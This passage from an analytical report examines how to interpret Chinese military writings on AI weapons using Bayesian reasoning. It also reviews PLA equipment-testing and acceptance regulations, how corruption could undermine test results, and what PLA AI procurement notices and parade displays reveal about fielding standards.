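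Of the three readings, only restraint is also a claim about what the PLA will do. Ruling out signaling and advocacy would show that the authors meant what they wrote, but an analyst would still need evidence that anyone acted on it.

Different readings can also be true of different texts. China's papers for the CCW can be signals, the sensor official Guo Yuansheng's articles can be requests for money, and the PLA Daily article on sycophancy can be a plain warning to officers. A single text can also have several motives. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, a guide to weighing evidence about single cases, suggest treating each mixture of motives as a separate hypothesis. For a president who abandons protectionist promises, they would compare five explanations, ranging from almost entirely for the voters' good to almost entirely for private gain.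 For Guo's articles, probably the best hypothesis is that he mostly wanted money but also had some real worry.

### How much a piece of evidence should count

Evidence favours one reading over another only if it is more probable under that reading. The chapter "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), a book based on articles for CIA analysts, uses fever as an example. A high temperature is good evidence that a patient is ill but poor evidence of which illness, because many illnesses cause it. A Chinese engineer's warning that neural networks are hard to explain is similarly weak evidence for any one reading, because we would expect it both from an engineer who is worried and from one who wants funding.

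The likelihood ratio can compare two readings, as it compared strict standards with lax ones. The example below compares restraint with advocacy and initially treats them as equally likely. All the probabilities are invented for illustration.

| Evidence | Probability under restraint | Probability under advocacy | Likelihood ratio | Chance of restraint afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | – | 50% |
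| A warning in a Chinese technical journal | 0.90 | 0.85 | 1.06 | 51% |
| A binding rule that delays a drone commanders want | 0.20 | 0.02 | 10 | 91% |

The journal warning barely changes the estimate because we would expect it under both readings. The rule is improbable under both, but it changes the estimate a great deal because it is much more probable under restraint. A cautious PLA would only occasionally hold up a drone that its commanders wanted, but institutes that write warnings to raise money would hardly ever push for such a delay, since it would annoy their customer. The rule is ten times as probable under restraint, so odds of 1.06 to 1 become 10.6 to 1.

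Fairfield and Charman recommend measuring the weight of evidence in decibels, with each tenfold increase in the likelihood ratio adding 10. The rule scores 10 decibels, which is strong but well short of the 30 they suggest for decisive evidence. The journal warning scores a quarter of a decibel. The statistician I. J. Good, whom they cite, thought that people cannot reliably judge differences in belief smaller than one decibel, so a single warning of this kind is too weak to notice.

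The 59 papers that Bresnick studied are each weak evidence, and their number does little to make up for that because they are not independent. Their authors read one another, write for the same editors and apply to the same funders, so anyone who has seen ten of the papers should expect the eleventh. If each paper had a likelihood ratio of 1.06, it would be a serious mistake to count them separately, which would raise the odds of restraint to about 29 to 1. Fairfield and Charman's rule is to ask how probable each new piece of evidence is given everything already counted. By that rule, the eleventh paper adds almost nothing unless it differs from the first ten, for instance because its author had something to lose by writing it.

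The author's identity is also part of the evidence. Fairfield and Charman advise against recording testimony as fact without noting its source. In Guo's case, the evidence is that a sensor industry representative, while asking for support, wrote that Chinese sensors are poor. Such a representative would be quite likely to write this even if the sensors were fairly good.

The probability of the rule under advocacy may be too low at 0.02, because a well-connected test institute could get a weapon delayed to bring itself more work. If the probability is 0.10, the ratio falls to 2 and the chance of restraint ends at 68 per cent instead of 91. The analyst is then less sure about the motive but just as sure about the standard, because the drone still has to wait for its trials. Anyone who can observe the rule therefore hardly needs to know why engineers asked for it.

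The PLA's motive matters more for weapons whose trials outsiders cannot see. If it delayed one drone because it was worried, it would probably treat a secret missile in a similar way, but it might not if the drone was delayed only because an institute won an argument about it.

Fairfield and Charman warn that nobody can specify such probabilities unambiguously in qualitative research, but they think the numbers can still help locate a disagreement. Here, two analysts might disagree only about whether a Chinese institute can delay a weapon that generals want, and they could look for past cases.

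### What each reading leads us to expect

The table below lists seven things an outsider might observe. The expectations in it are all uncertain, and a text written with mixed motives would match a mixture of them.

| Observation | Restraint | Signaling | Advocacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language and venue | Chinese, in orders, manuals and professional journals | English, or outlets that foreigners follow | Chinese, in journals that funders and planners read |
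| Timing | After failed trials or accidents | Around diplomatic meetings | Before budgets and calls for projects |
| What the author requests | A fix or a delay, even at the author's own expense | Limits on other countries | Money for a remedy that the author's employer sells |
| Numerical thresholds | Present, and binding on suppliers | Rare, because critics could hold China to them | Present where the author's employer can measure or meet them |
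| Cancelled or delayed programmes | Some wanted weapons wait for better test results | No more than usual | No more than usual, unless delay brings in work |
| Punishment for skipped tests | Officers or suppliers lose posts or contracts | Little, or a case that China publicizes abroad | Little, since suppliers would suffer |
| Chinese and English versions | The same substance, with more detail in Chinese | More caution in English than in Chinese | The request for money mainly in Chinese |

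Language and venue help separate signaling from the other two readings, but they barely help separate restraint from advocacy. An engineer with sincere concerns and one seeking funding would both write in Chinese, often for the same journal. Even English texts can be hard to classify. Blasko quotes the deputy political commissar of the South Sea Fleet, who said in a 2016 English-language report that the navy had technological weaknesses and that "what we need now is the government's determination and investment". The language suggests a foreign audience, but the appeal for investment seems to be addressed to the Chinese government.

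An author's recommendations are more useful for separating restraint from advocacy. If an engineer at an arms company recommends postponing the company's own missile, the engineer is probably not trying to promote its products. If the engineer recommends a new simulator instead, the motive could be worry, ambition or both, and we don't learn much from the recommendation until we know who makes simulators.

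Delays are hard to interpret because weapons programmes everywhere run late, for reasons such as engine failures, funding shortages and the arrest of a programme's director. A drone's delay supports the restraint reading only if a failed or missing test caused it, and the support is strongest if commanders badly wanted the drone. Blasko and Gunnell recommend comparing the PLA's self-assessments with what it does and with what it refrains from doing. If a drone performs well at exhibitions for years but never reaches units, the PLA might be refraining from fielding it, or the drone might be too expensive.

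Evidence of punishment would be especially valuable. The CMC has warned against fabricated training results, but a case in which an officer lost a post for accepting a drone that had not undergone its trials would be much more informative. To punish the officer, the PLA would have to accept disruption to a programme and embarrassment for the officer's superiors. The punishment would also give other officers a reason to insist on the trials.

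### What spoils the tests

China is most likely to hide the evidence that would be most informative. In February 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China released new rules on military information online. *The Blind Spots in Chinese Military Studies* (Morris, 2026) cites a CNN report that the prohibited subjects include the development and testing of weapons systems. A Chinese blogger who wrote that a drone had failed its trials could presumably get into trouble, even if the post praised the testers for rejecting it.

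Secrecy weakens some kinds of evidence more than others. The rule that delays a wanted drone shows this, with even odds and the same invented probabilities. If outsiders would learn of every such rule, finding none would lower the chance of restraint from 50 to 45 per cent. If they would learn of only half, finding none would lower it to 48 per cent, and if they would learn of one in 20, it would hardly change. But finding a rule would still multiply the odds of restraint by ten, provided that the PLA was equally secretive under both readings. Outsiders should therefore take the discovery of a strict rule seriously but give little weight to a failure to find one.

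That condition may not hold, because a military that wants to seem responsible could publish its strictest rules and keep its exemptions secret. A published rule would then be weaker evidence than the example suggests.

Foreign access to the warnings has also changed. In 2023, the year Bresnick took his snapshot of the journal database, China limited foreign access to it. Victor (2024), in *China’s Thickening Information Fog*, reports that some access returned in 2024 but that some journals on national security remained closed. He also cites the Berlin research institute MERICS, which found that Chinese ministries published 88 per cent of their top-level policy documents in 2015 and 68 per cent in 2022. Morris adds that *China Military Science*, one of the PLA's most authoritative journals, no longer seems to be publicly available. If a new search finds fewer warnings than Bresnick did, the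 drop could reflect either less concern among the writers or less foreign access to the journals they publish in.

Foreign attention can also reduce the available evidence. In their chapter in Frohman and Rausch, Blasko and Gunnell suggest that PLA Daily's self-critical slogans became rarer because Chinese counterintelligence had noticed foreigners reading them. If they are right, this is evidence against the theory that the slogans were meant to deceive foreigners, since a deceiver would have welcomed the attention. It also means that studies like Bresnick's and Lim's may help make their own sources scarcer.

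Censorship can make honest authors look like careerists. Complaints about specific Chinese failings are the best evidence of sincerity, but they are also what an editor is most likely to cut. A worried engineer might submit a paper about a particular missile and see it published as four pages on the importance of trustworthy algorithms, which an engineer with no worries could also have written.

Silence on a topic is hard to interpret for similar reasons. Lim found that PLA Daily used the phrase "fabricated data" 24 times in the first half of 2026, compared with six times in all of 2025. Well over a hundred articles discuss AI alongside data integrity. But Lim's searches for articles linking bad AI data to officers' fear of the purges returned only articles about civilian statistical fraud, tampering by adversaries and technical flaws in datasets.

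Lim considers two explanations for why the newspaper has not published the connection between Xi's purges and damage to the PLA's AI. The weaker claim is that nobody can publish it because it would blame the purges, and the stronger claim is that the institution has not recognized the problem. Lim concludes that open sources cannot settle which is true, and relies only on the weaker claim. Lim thus reads the newspaper's omissions as cautiously as its articles on human command.

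Officers can raise problems in classified reports and closed meetings, and a tester who suspects a supplier's data can reject them without explaining the politics to a newspaper. Lim therefore goes too far in arguing that an army cannot address a problem its officers cannot discuss publicly. If PLA Daily never mentioned a skipped weapons trial, we would learn something about its editors but very little about the testers.

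Analysts' own expectations can also mislead them. Morris has played the Chinese side in wargames alongside colleagues who wanted to attack Japanese or Philippine civilians early in a conflict, or even launch pre-emptive nuclear strikes on American targets. He thinks this contradicted both Chinese military texts and China's past conduct, and that his colleagues were imagining what Americans would do in China's place. Analysts of AI weapons could make the same kind of error in either direction. Those who have watched American programmes struggle through years of trials may assume that the PLA has similar testers with similar powers, while those who expect China to cut corners may dismiss every warning as propaganda. Morris calls Chinese doctrinal texts "guideposts, not predictors" of behaviour, and engineers' papers deserve no more trust.

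The possibility of deception makes these habits harder to correct. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* advises analysts not to reject deception merely because they have seen no sign of it, since a competent deceiver would leave few signs. That is sensible, but it could mean that no evidence would ever count against the signaling reading. The chapter does let analysts reject deception after a systematic search has found no sign of it, but such a search requires someone to decide in advance what to look for.

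### Two studies that open sources allow

Satellite images sometimes show whether a Chinese statement was true. As the Asan Forum article points out, they quickly showed that China had broken Xi's 2015 pledge not to militarize the Spratly Islands. Satellite images cannot show whether a drone's software passed its trials, so a study of fielding standards has to rely mainly on documents.

A researcher could compare the dates of PLA Daily's articles on human control since 2018, and of the military's English-language news, with the dates of the CCW's meetings in Geneva. Lim offers article-level counts on request, which would save some of the work. The study would need to cover many meetings, because a burst of articles during one would prove little. The newspaper's 2025 articles on the commander's final authority averaged about six a fortnight, and if they appeared at random, about one fortnight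 in 13 would contain ten or more. Ten fortnights at the 2025 rate would contain about 59 articles, so 80 would be hard to attribute to chance. Because the number of articles has risen over the years, the researcher should compare each meeting with the weeks around it.

The same study could compare the dates on which technical journals received papers with the deadlines for government research funding. It could also check whether warnings increase after the Chinese press reports a failure in training. These results would count against each reading:

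- Signaling would lose support if articles on human control were no more common during diplomatic meetings, and if the English articles were no more cautious than the Chinese ones.
- Advocacy would lose support if papers that request paid remedies were no more common before funding deadlines than at other times.
- Restraint would lose support if reported failures produced no new warnings, or if the warnings about a type of weapon stopped as soon as the PLA began to promote it.

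The other study would follow particular requests, such as the one for missile-testing datasets, to see what happened to them. Bresnick's log of each paper's concerns and recommendations already provides much of the groundwork. A researcher could use his keywords to extend the log to later years, after correcting the published list, which gives the same Chinese terms for "nuclear weapons" as for "deterrence".

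For each remedy a paper requests, the researcher would search five years of standards catalogues, contract awards and requests for proposal (RFPs), the published notices that invite companies to bid. The researcher would check whether the PLA paid for the remedy, whether the author's employer got the work, and whether a later RFP required suppliers to pass a test that used the remedy. The researcher would also need a comparison group of institutes that do similar work but published no warnings, because large arms companies win many contracts whatever their engineers write.

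It would count against restraint if the PLA bought the missile datasets but never required a supplier to test a missile on them, since the purchase would not have led to a stricter standard. It would count against advocacy if the institutes that published warnings won no more of the related work than the comparison group. Signaling would look weaker if the PLA spent heavily on fixing faults that Chinese diplomats never mentioned, because a government has little reason to repair a weakness it has invented for foreigners.

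Even a clear result would have limits, because public notices leave out secret programmes and a request for proposals shows what a buyer demanded, not what it accepted. The researcher should write down the expected results before starting. Someone else should remove the authors' names and employers before anyone classifies the papers, because a reader who knows that an engineer works for an arms company will be tempted to see the paper as a sales pitch.

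## Chinese rules for testing and accepting weapons

The PLA has had a binding regulation on testing military equipment since 2022, which is better evidence of its fielding standards than another journal paper would be. CGTN's *Xi signs order to promulgate regulations on military equipment experiment, assessment* (2022) reported that the regulation (军队装备试验鉴定规定) has 56 articles in 11 chapters, took effect on 10 February that year, and is the fundamental rule for this work. Xi signed the order as chairman of the CMC, so it binds officers.

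*China introduces equipment testing guidelines* (Grevatt, 2022) lists the stages covered by China's equipment testing regulation, from performance testing through combat trials to assessment in service. The regulation is, in its own words, "fully focused on preparing for wars", and it refers to intelligentization. The published summaries do not mention a separate procedure for AI, error rates or numbers of trials.

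The regulation still appears to be in force, though Xi has since revised a related one. Xinhua's *Xi signs order to promulgate revised regulations on military equipment research* (2025) describes the revised version, which took effect in March 2025. Its 49 articles cover quality control, acceptance procedures and other matters, and aim for high quality, efficiency and low costs. Procurement has had its own regulations since 2021, and Global Times' *New regulations to provide PLA with rapid, combat-oriented equipment deliveries* reported that they contain measures to generate combat capability rapidly. Officials who follow all three sets of regulations must be thorough, work quickly and keep costs low.

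### From prototype to service

*Terms for equipment procurement contract surveillance* (2023), the CMC Equipment Development Department's glossary for officers who supervise arms contracts, describes the stages most clearly. It is one of China's national military standards (GJB).

| Stage | Who runs it | What it should establish |
|---|---|---|
| Performance verification test | The manufacturer | Whether the design performs as intended |
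| Performance qualification test | A test and appraisal organization | Whether the weapon meets its technical requirements |
| Status appraisal | Not named | Whether its performance meets the requirements set for the project |
| Operational test | Not named | How well it works in near-combat conditions against an opponent |
| Fielding finalization | Not named | Whether it is fit for its mission and ready for mass production |
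| In-service assessment | Not named | Whether it meets the needs of the units that have it |

The imaginary drone that hunts armoured vehicles would go through them roughly like this. Its maker flies it until the design works. A test organization then measures its range, accuracy and limits. If the results satisfy the status appraisal, the factory builds a small batch, partly to supply drones for the operational test. In that test, an opposing force might jam the drones and hide its vehicles. Fielding finalization depends on those results, on whether China can supply the parts securely, and on whether the manuals are good enough for troops to plan with.

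The test master plan (试验总案) sets out what testers will measure and how. Any maximum error rate or required number of trials would be in this plan or in the project's development requirements. Outsiders don't normally see either document, so they cannot tell whether the PLA would require 100 trials of such a drone or 3,000.

Once the factory is producing the drone, officers called military representatives inspect the deliveries and accept or reject them. A separate 2023 standard, 装备检验验收要求 ("Requirements for equipment inspection and acceptance"), covers this work. Such an inspection can show that a drone matches the approved design, but every drone that matches will share the design's flaws, such as misidentifying buses as tanks.

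It is also unclear who signs the final approval. The glossary refers only to "prescribed authority". Zhou Chenming, a researcher at a Beijing think tank, told Chan in *China's military 'gets final say on weapons' with new combat-readiness rules* that the 2022 regulation was mainly meant to let the PLA make the final decision, because the PLA is the consumer. This should make it harder for an arms company to approve its own product, but it does less about officers who have spent years on a project and want it to succeed. One navy department was responsible for equipment from the first plans through testing to delivery, according to *PLA Navy Equipment Department & Support Department* (2025), which relies here on a 2007 source.

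### What the approval leaves out

The glossary's definition of fielding finalization covers performance, combat effectiveness, suitability, supply, production quality and documentation. It doesn't mention civilians, the law or whether a person approves each strike, so an official could follow it exactly without considering any of them. China could deal with these issues elsewhere, for instance in a separate legal review or in a project's development requirements.

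The rules give safety some protection. The glossary puts faults that endanger people in its most serious category. The CMC Equipment Development Department's *Configuration management* (2022) is the military standard for keeping a product and its documents consistent. It forbids waivers for severe departures from a product's specification, including those that affect safety or reliability, if the product is going into qualification tests, operational tests or regular delivery. Taken literally, this is strict, but it covers only what the specification contains. For example, the drone could attack ambulances without departing from its specification if the specification set no limit on such attacks.

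The same standard allows two ways to produce weapons before all the tests are complete. First, officials can approve production before fielding finalization, and the standard's guidance lists batches already delivered by that point. The makers must later check that these early weapons match the version submitted for approval. Second, some products need only the status appraisal and can go straight from it to mass production. Such a product might never undergo an operational test, since that test exists to inform fielding finalization. These arrangements may be sensible for a radio or a spare part, and other militaries also start production early, but they would be much more worrying for a drone that selects its own targets.

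### How the general rules fit AI

AI software falls under these rules because the glossary counts software as equipment. The procedure for handling faults could be surprisingly demanding. When a fault appears, Chinese engineers are supposed to "return it to zero" (归零), which means locating it exactly, explaining its mechanism, reproducing it, showing that the remedy works and looking for the same fault elsewhere. If the drone attacked one of its own side's tanks in haze, engineers could probably reproduce the error by feeding the same images to the network, but explaining it would be much harder if the network were large. A lenient examiner might accept "too few hazy images in the training data" as the mechanism, but a strict one could hold up the drone for years over the missing explanation.

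Updates also complicate testing. Three thousand good trials of one version of a network may not show how well the next will work, because retraining can improve its performance in haze and worsen it at dusk. The configuration standard requires a dedicated record of every software change during qualification and operational tests. For approved products, it sorts ordinary changes into three classes. The top two require an application, an assessment and approval from the buyer or its supervisors. For the lowest, the supplier only has to issue a notice. If officials put retraining in the lowest class, the drone's behaviour could change a great deal without anyone in the PLA approving it.

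### Standards for AI in particular

Open sources do not establish whether the PLA has a military standard specifically for AI weapons, and one could exist but be restricted. The publicly available software rules are general. For example, the quality rules of Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics apply GJB 5000B, a standard for managing software development, to the university's military software projects. Good management makes it easier to find out who changed a program and why, but it doesn't show that the program can recognise a tank.

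The State Council and CMC's 1984 measures on military standardization (军用标准化管理办法) make these standards the common technical basis for defence research, production and use. But the configuration standard lets suppliers tailor its requirements if they can justify the changes.

Less official bodies have moved faster on AI. Between September and November 2025, the Chinese Institute of Command and Control, a learned society, issued at least five standards relevant to concerns about AI weapons. Three cover the reliability, functional safety and testability of "complex intelligent systems". The other two cover verification testing and the evaluation of effectiveness for unmanned systems that work together. Five years earlier, the CETC engineer Xu Chenhua was still proposing a framework for such standards. But a society's standards are voluntary, and they would bind a drone's supplier only if a contract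 or regulation adopted them.

Many other documents are only proposals. He, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Research on the Comprehensive Test Standard for UAV Swarm*, recommend standards for testing drone swarms through a mix of simulation and real flights. Their proposal deserves more attention than most because they work at the China Aero-Polytechnology Establishment, which is listed first among the organizations that drafted the configuration standard, so they may know how to get a proposal adopted as a standard.

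Swarms are especially hard to test. In *Review on Evaluation and Theoretical Methods of Unmanned Swarm Test*, Liang, Hou and colleagues (2020) explained that cooperating drones produce behaviour that no single drone shows, which is well beyond the scope of traditional testing. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2024) still found unclear indicators and vague standards, though they submitted their review in March 2022, only six weeks after the new regulation.

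Yan and Liu (2023), at the Air Force Engineering University, score the autonomy of ground-attack drones by rating them on perception, planning, execution, safety management and learning, then combining the ratings using weights. In a simulation of three drones, they found that the method could distinguish their levels of autonomy. A combined score would be a poor test for acceptance, though, because high ratings elsewhere can offset a low one for safety. In a simplified version with equal weights, a drone that scores 3 out of 10 for safety and 9 for everything else averages 7.8, which beats a drone that scores 7.5 throughout. An acceptance board that cared about safety would need a separate minimum for it.

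Yan and Liu also start from the view that ground-attack drones must be highly autonomous, so their scale measures progress towards that goal. *Overview of Development of Autonomous Evaluation Architecture for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, by Liu, Dou and Wang (2024) of the Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute, reviews foreign methods. It recommends building a framework suited to China that reflects the views of both engineers and the people who would fight with the drones. Liu, Dou and Wang evidently did not think China had a satisfactory framework yet.

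### Ranges and simulations

The PLA has run weapons test centres at Baicheng and Huayin for decades, but outsiders know much less about where it tests AI. Some of the testing takes place on computers. In 2025, for example, researchers at the National University of Defense Technology's test centre modelled an urban assault with humanoid robots.

Zhong, Zhang and Wu of the PLA's Unit 63966 built digital models of terrain and other conditions for the operational test of one piece of equipment. They found digital testing quicker and cheaper than trials with real equipment (*Digital equipment testing in the context of IT-based warfare*, 2024).

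This could make 3,000 trials of the imaginary drone practical, but the trials would no longer be independent in the way the statistics require. If the programmers have misjudged how haze scatters light, all 3,000 trials contain the same mistake, and running another 3,000 won't reveal it. Zhong and colleagues rightly check their models against real tests repeatedly. How well this works for AI depends on whether those tests include the conditions that would cause the network to make mistakes.

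### Xi's call for testing

In his July 2026 remarks, Xi may have been asking for a more honest measure of how well units fight, rather than talking about weapons approval. The regulation calls weapons approval 试验鉴定, "test and appraisal", while Xi spoke of 检验评估, "checking and assessment". In Xinhua's English report, the phrase comes between calls to strengthen the integration of combat capabilities and to bolster training and readiness.

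If Xi did mean weapons, he was asking for little that was new. The glossary already bases fielding finalization on the results of combat-realistic tests, and it uses Xi's word for "combat-realistic" (实战化). In that case, he may have suspected that people were ignoring the requirement, or he may just have been repeating official language.

Neither interpretation suggests stricter safety for its own sake. Xi's standard for judging modernization is "always" combat effectiveness, according to Reuters' *China’s Xi urges deeper anti-graft fight in military, Xinhua reports* (2026).

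Other parts of the speech could affect testers more. Xi pressed the PLA to meet its 2027 goals, which gives an acceptance board a reason to hurry. But the board also has a reason not to sign a false report, because he called for better supervision of major projects and a continued fight against corruption.

### Whether officials keep the rules

The department that issues these standards has been at the centre of the military's corruption scandals. WordDisk's *Equipment Development Department of the Central Military Commission* lists Zhang Youxia as the department's first director. He has been under investigation since January 2026. The party expelled his successor, Li Shangfu, in June 2024 for taking and paying bribes. In July 2023, the department asked the public to report misconduct in its tenders going back to October 2017, soon after Li took over.

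None of this proves that a defective weapon passed its tests. A bribe may decide which of two good suppliers wins a contract, and Zhang's fall may have had more to do with politics than with procurement. But a supplier who can buy a contract might also be able to buy a test result, and even a few false results would undermine a strict rule. A drone that errs once in 1,000 encounters has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 3,000 honest trials without an error. If one test report in ten is falsified so that any drone passes, the chance of passing rises to about 15 per cent (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1). Requiring 10,000 trials would lower it only to about 10 per cent, because the false reports would remain. Beyond some point, preventing false reports would improve a military's drones more than adding trials would.

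The PLA has tried to make its people more honest. Wang Changqin told PLA Daily in October 2019 that the PLA had introduced lifelong accountability for the quality of weapons and was building a test system to make sure they suited real combat. Lifelong accountability should make officials more careful about approving a doubtful drone, but it also gives those who have already approved one a reason to hide its faults.

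The CMC's 2025 disciplinary rules against "fabricated training results" show that commanders consider falsification common or serious enough to name, though the phrase refers to training rather than weapons trials. Falsified training results matter for weapons mainly because in-service assessment presumably relies on what units report. A battalion that invents its exercise scores will probably also misreport how its drones performed in those exercises.

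Even honest testers may sometimes be unable to do what the rules require. *Analysis of operational test and case evaluation of USAF space equipment*, a 2020 Chinese study, described operational testing of China's space equipment as a new and extremely difficult obligation. It examined American practice for ways to test more efficiently and so field equipment faster. Testers of AI weapons are probably in a similar position, because they are required to test in near-combat conditions but do not yet have agreed methods for doing so.

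Outsiders cannot check much of this because they don't see test results, the reasons for approving early production, or the weapons that failed and never appeared in public. The published regulations don't show whether the PLA rejects many of its AI drones or none.

### How the rules bear on the three readings

The rules provide a way for warnings to affect which weapons are fielded, which the restraint reading would otherwise lack. Someone who fears that a drone will fail under jamming can point to the required operational test, and an honest board could refuse the drone based on the result. But the PLA would want this test for a tank or a torpedo too, and would probably have written the 2022 regulation even if no Chinese engineer had ever criticized a neural network. The regulation therefore gives reason to expect fairly demanding tests of effectiveness, and the warnings add little to that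 expectation. The public rules offer the restraint reading almost no support on protecting civilians or maintaining human control.

Signaling to foreigners is a poor explanation for these documents. The glossary is in Chinese and covers topics such as factory inspections and late payments. When state media publicized the 2021 and 2022 regulations in English, they stressed readiness for war. A government using its testing rules to reassure foreigners would have talked about safety.

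The advocacy reading fits the AI-specific work better, since much of that work comes from institutes and societies that also write standards. So far, outsiders can identify proposals and voluntary standards that the work has produced, but no binding requirement for AI weapons. That may change, since the China Aero-Polytechnology Establishment helps write binding standards as well as papers.

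## What the Chinese military is buying and fielding

The PLA doesn't publish the test plans for its AI weapons, but some of its purchasing notices are public. They show what units want, how soon they want it and occasionally how well it has to work. Because the PLA spends money on what it orders, its purchases are usually better evidence of its priorities than its articles are. The purchases reveal less about how strictly it tests what it receives.

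In *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026), Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul of CSET drew on more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposal that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They used keywords and a language model to find the requests in a larger collection, had a model translate them, and read a large subset. The requests are not all for weapons, because the definition of "AI-related" covers data management and virtual reality as well as autonomous vehicles.

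The authors found no request for a major weapons system. Most of the notices they reviewed have fairly small budgets, and many require the supplier to finish within three to six months of signing the contract. They think many of these are trial purchases, and that the PLA may not expect much from any single one. They also think the PLA publishes such specific requests to attract commercial companies from outside the traditional arms industry, although many notices exclude firms that have operated for less than three years.

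Most of the targeting requests concern finding, locating and tracking targets, which happens before anyone decides to fire. Units wanted software to spot camouflaged people, help missiles distinguish targets from background clutter, and improve torpedo homing. The sensing requests include programs that recognize submarines by sound and that combine images from many satellites, some foreign-owned. The cyber requests include decoy systems that lure intruders so defenders can study them. The decision support requests range from tools for predicting social unrest to a system that controls more than 80 airborne assets at once, over distances of more than 200 miles.

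The study has large gaps, the most important being that its data do not show whether any supplier delivered something that worked, or whether the PLA adopted it. It also leaves out classified notices and leaves most robots and autonomous vehicles to later papers. The authors did not count requests by type, so readers cannot tell what share involved targeting. The notices are no longer online and the authors withhold their sources, so other researchers cannot easily check the quotations.

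Some contracts followed. McFaul and colleagues studied 2,857 award notices from the same two years, and the winners include research institutions without well-documented defence ties, whose products had clear military uses. Dividing 2,857 by 9,000 would not give a success rate, because the PLA may publish a notice of intent and then a tender for the same purchase. An award also shows only that the PLA chose a supplier, which may still fail.

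### Paying to fix the faults

Several PLA requests match concerns in Chinese technical journals about jamming, poor sensors and hidden backdoors. The PLA asked for algorithms to counter jamming, software to enhance weak sensor signals, and tools to find backdoors. These requests count against the idea that the PLA made up its technical weaknesses to mislead foreigners.

These requests are much less useful for telling restraint from advocacy. An institute that wanted funding would welcome them, and an army in a hurry to field drones would also want protection against jamming. None of the study's examples is a request for a way to stop a weapon after launch or for a test of how it behaves around civilians. But such requests would most likely appear in notices for uncrewed vehicles, which the study mostly leaves out.

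### Requirements with numbers

The clearest accuracy requirements are for cameras that guard military bases. Some units wanted an "erroneous capture rate" below one in 10 million, and up to 97 per cent accuracy in identifying people photographed from 60 degrees to the side. Others wanted to detect people and small drones more than three kilometres away, or to track at least 350 vehicles at once.

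PLA buyers can evidently write a measurable threshold when they want one, but checking that a product meets it is harder. By the arithmetic used earlier for the imaginary drone, a tester would need about 30 million trials without an error to show with 95 per cent confidence that an error rate is below one in 10 million. Software that processes 100 stored pictures a second could finish in under four days, but a camera at a gate that 10,000 people pass each day would need more than eight years. A buyer with a deadline of a few months would have to rely on stored pictures, which may not resemble those taken at that gate on a wet night, or on the supplier's word.

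The 97 per cent figure is loose because it is worded as "up to" 97 per cent. A camera that reached 97 per cent in good light but only 60 per cent in rain would still meet it. Probasco and colleagues also found that the requirements for base security systems were strikingly similar. Units may have copied them from a common template or a manufacturer's brochure. If so, the numbers reflect what is on the market more than what the PLA insists on.

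When a camera makes a mistake, a guard may stop the wrong person. The study reports no comparable figure for software that guides weapons. Buyers may require more of that software, since the authors say the required data quality is usually higher for guiding munitions. But they used that assumption, among other signs, to sort requests that could have been for either targeting or surveillance, so the sorted notices can't confirm it.

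### What a short deadline implies

A three-month deadline leaves about 65 working days. Even if a supplier had already built the drone that hunts armoured vehicles and did nothing but test it, the supplier would have to run 46 trials a day to complete 3,000 in one set of conditions, with no time to correct a fault and start again. A supplier in that position will probably run far fewer. Officers who get used to receiving AI in three months may also lose patience with a test centre that asks for two years, and in a crisis a commander might keep the prototype.

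The same deadlines could also belong to a strict system, because an army with demanding standards expects most prototypes to fail and so has good reason to buy cheap ones. Suppose the PLA buys 20 competing recognition programs at $250,000 each, tests them all in haze and under jamming, and rejects 18. Before buying 1,000 drones, it would have spent $5 million to learn which two programs deserve further work. Those two would then enter the formal approval process.

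Short deadlines are therefore weak evidence. Suppose the PLA would set them with probability 0.7 if its standards were strict and 0.8 if they were lax (these numbers are also invented). An analyst who gave strict standards a 30 per cent chance should then lower that to about 27 per cent after seeing short deadlines. Details that the study could not provide would be much stronger evidence.

| Evidence | Suggests loose standards | Suggests strict standards later |
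|---|---|---|
| Acceptance criteria | The supplier gets paid after a demonstration | Payment depends on a stated error rate under jamming |
| Follow-on orders | Nearly every prototype leads to a large order | Few do, and the later orders set harder tests |
| Time from prototype to unit | A few weeks, for a drone that selects targets | Long enough for trials against an opponent |

Each of these signs could mislead on its own. The PLA might drop 18 programs because they cost too much, or because investigators arrested the officer who ordered them. Going from prototype to unit in a few weeks would be alarming for the drone but reasonable for software that translates technical manuals. The most convincing evidence would be a second order for the same product, with the test that the first version failed listed in the order.

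### Display, trial and fielding

Reports on Chinese AI often do not distinguish between displaying, trying and fielding a weapon. A military displays a weapon by showing it in public, tries it when troops or testers use it to learn what it can do, and fields it when operational units have it for their regular missions.

The best-known display was the Victory Day parade of September 2025. *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), a *Foreign Affairs* article by Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul, lists uncrewed ground vehicles, aerial and underwater drones, and collaborative combat aircraft, which are autonomous jets that fly alongside piloted ones. Some of these may already be in service, but their appearance in the parade doesn't prove it. A jet described as autonomous might choose its own targets, or it might hold formation and avoid collisions by itself while a pilot in a nearby aircraft approves each missile.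 The article doesn't explain which applies to the aircraft in the parade.

The three authors acknowledge that Chinese state media may oversell uncrewed systems but conclude that the PLA "is delivering". Their examples are drone swarms in development and requests for robot dogs and humanoid robots, neither of which amounts to delivery. A month earlier, they wrote in the CSET study that they could not tell how successfully the PLA was adopting AI. They also want Washington to prototype faster, which is easier to argue for if the PLA is already delivering.

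Drone swarms are at least in development. According to the article, the PLA is building swarms that can identify and track an enemy and coordinate their attacks, and it has separately requested large quantities of small, cheap drones. The article doesn't describe when, if ever, a person would approve a strike. *Autonomous Battlefield* (Cheung and McReynolds, 2025) reports that the PLA relied heavily on drones in simulated Taiwan Strait operations, which ended with precision airdrops in support of an amphibious landing. A drone with good navigation can deliver ammunition to a beach even if it can't recognize a tank, so these exercises are better evidence that the PLA intends to use many drones than that it trusts them to select targets.

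ISW's *Lessons-learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) argues that the PLA's long investment in AI-enabled swarms, both financial and theoretical, is probably skewing the lessons it draws from Ukraine and the Middle East. ISW is writing about foreign wars, but if the PLA interprets those wars in favour of its existing programmes, it might do the same with a disappointing trial. That would be a reason to expect swarms to reach units with more faults than the engineers' papers suggest is acceptable.

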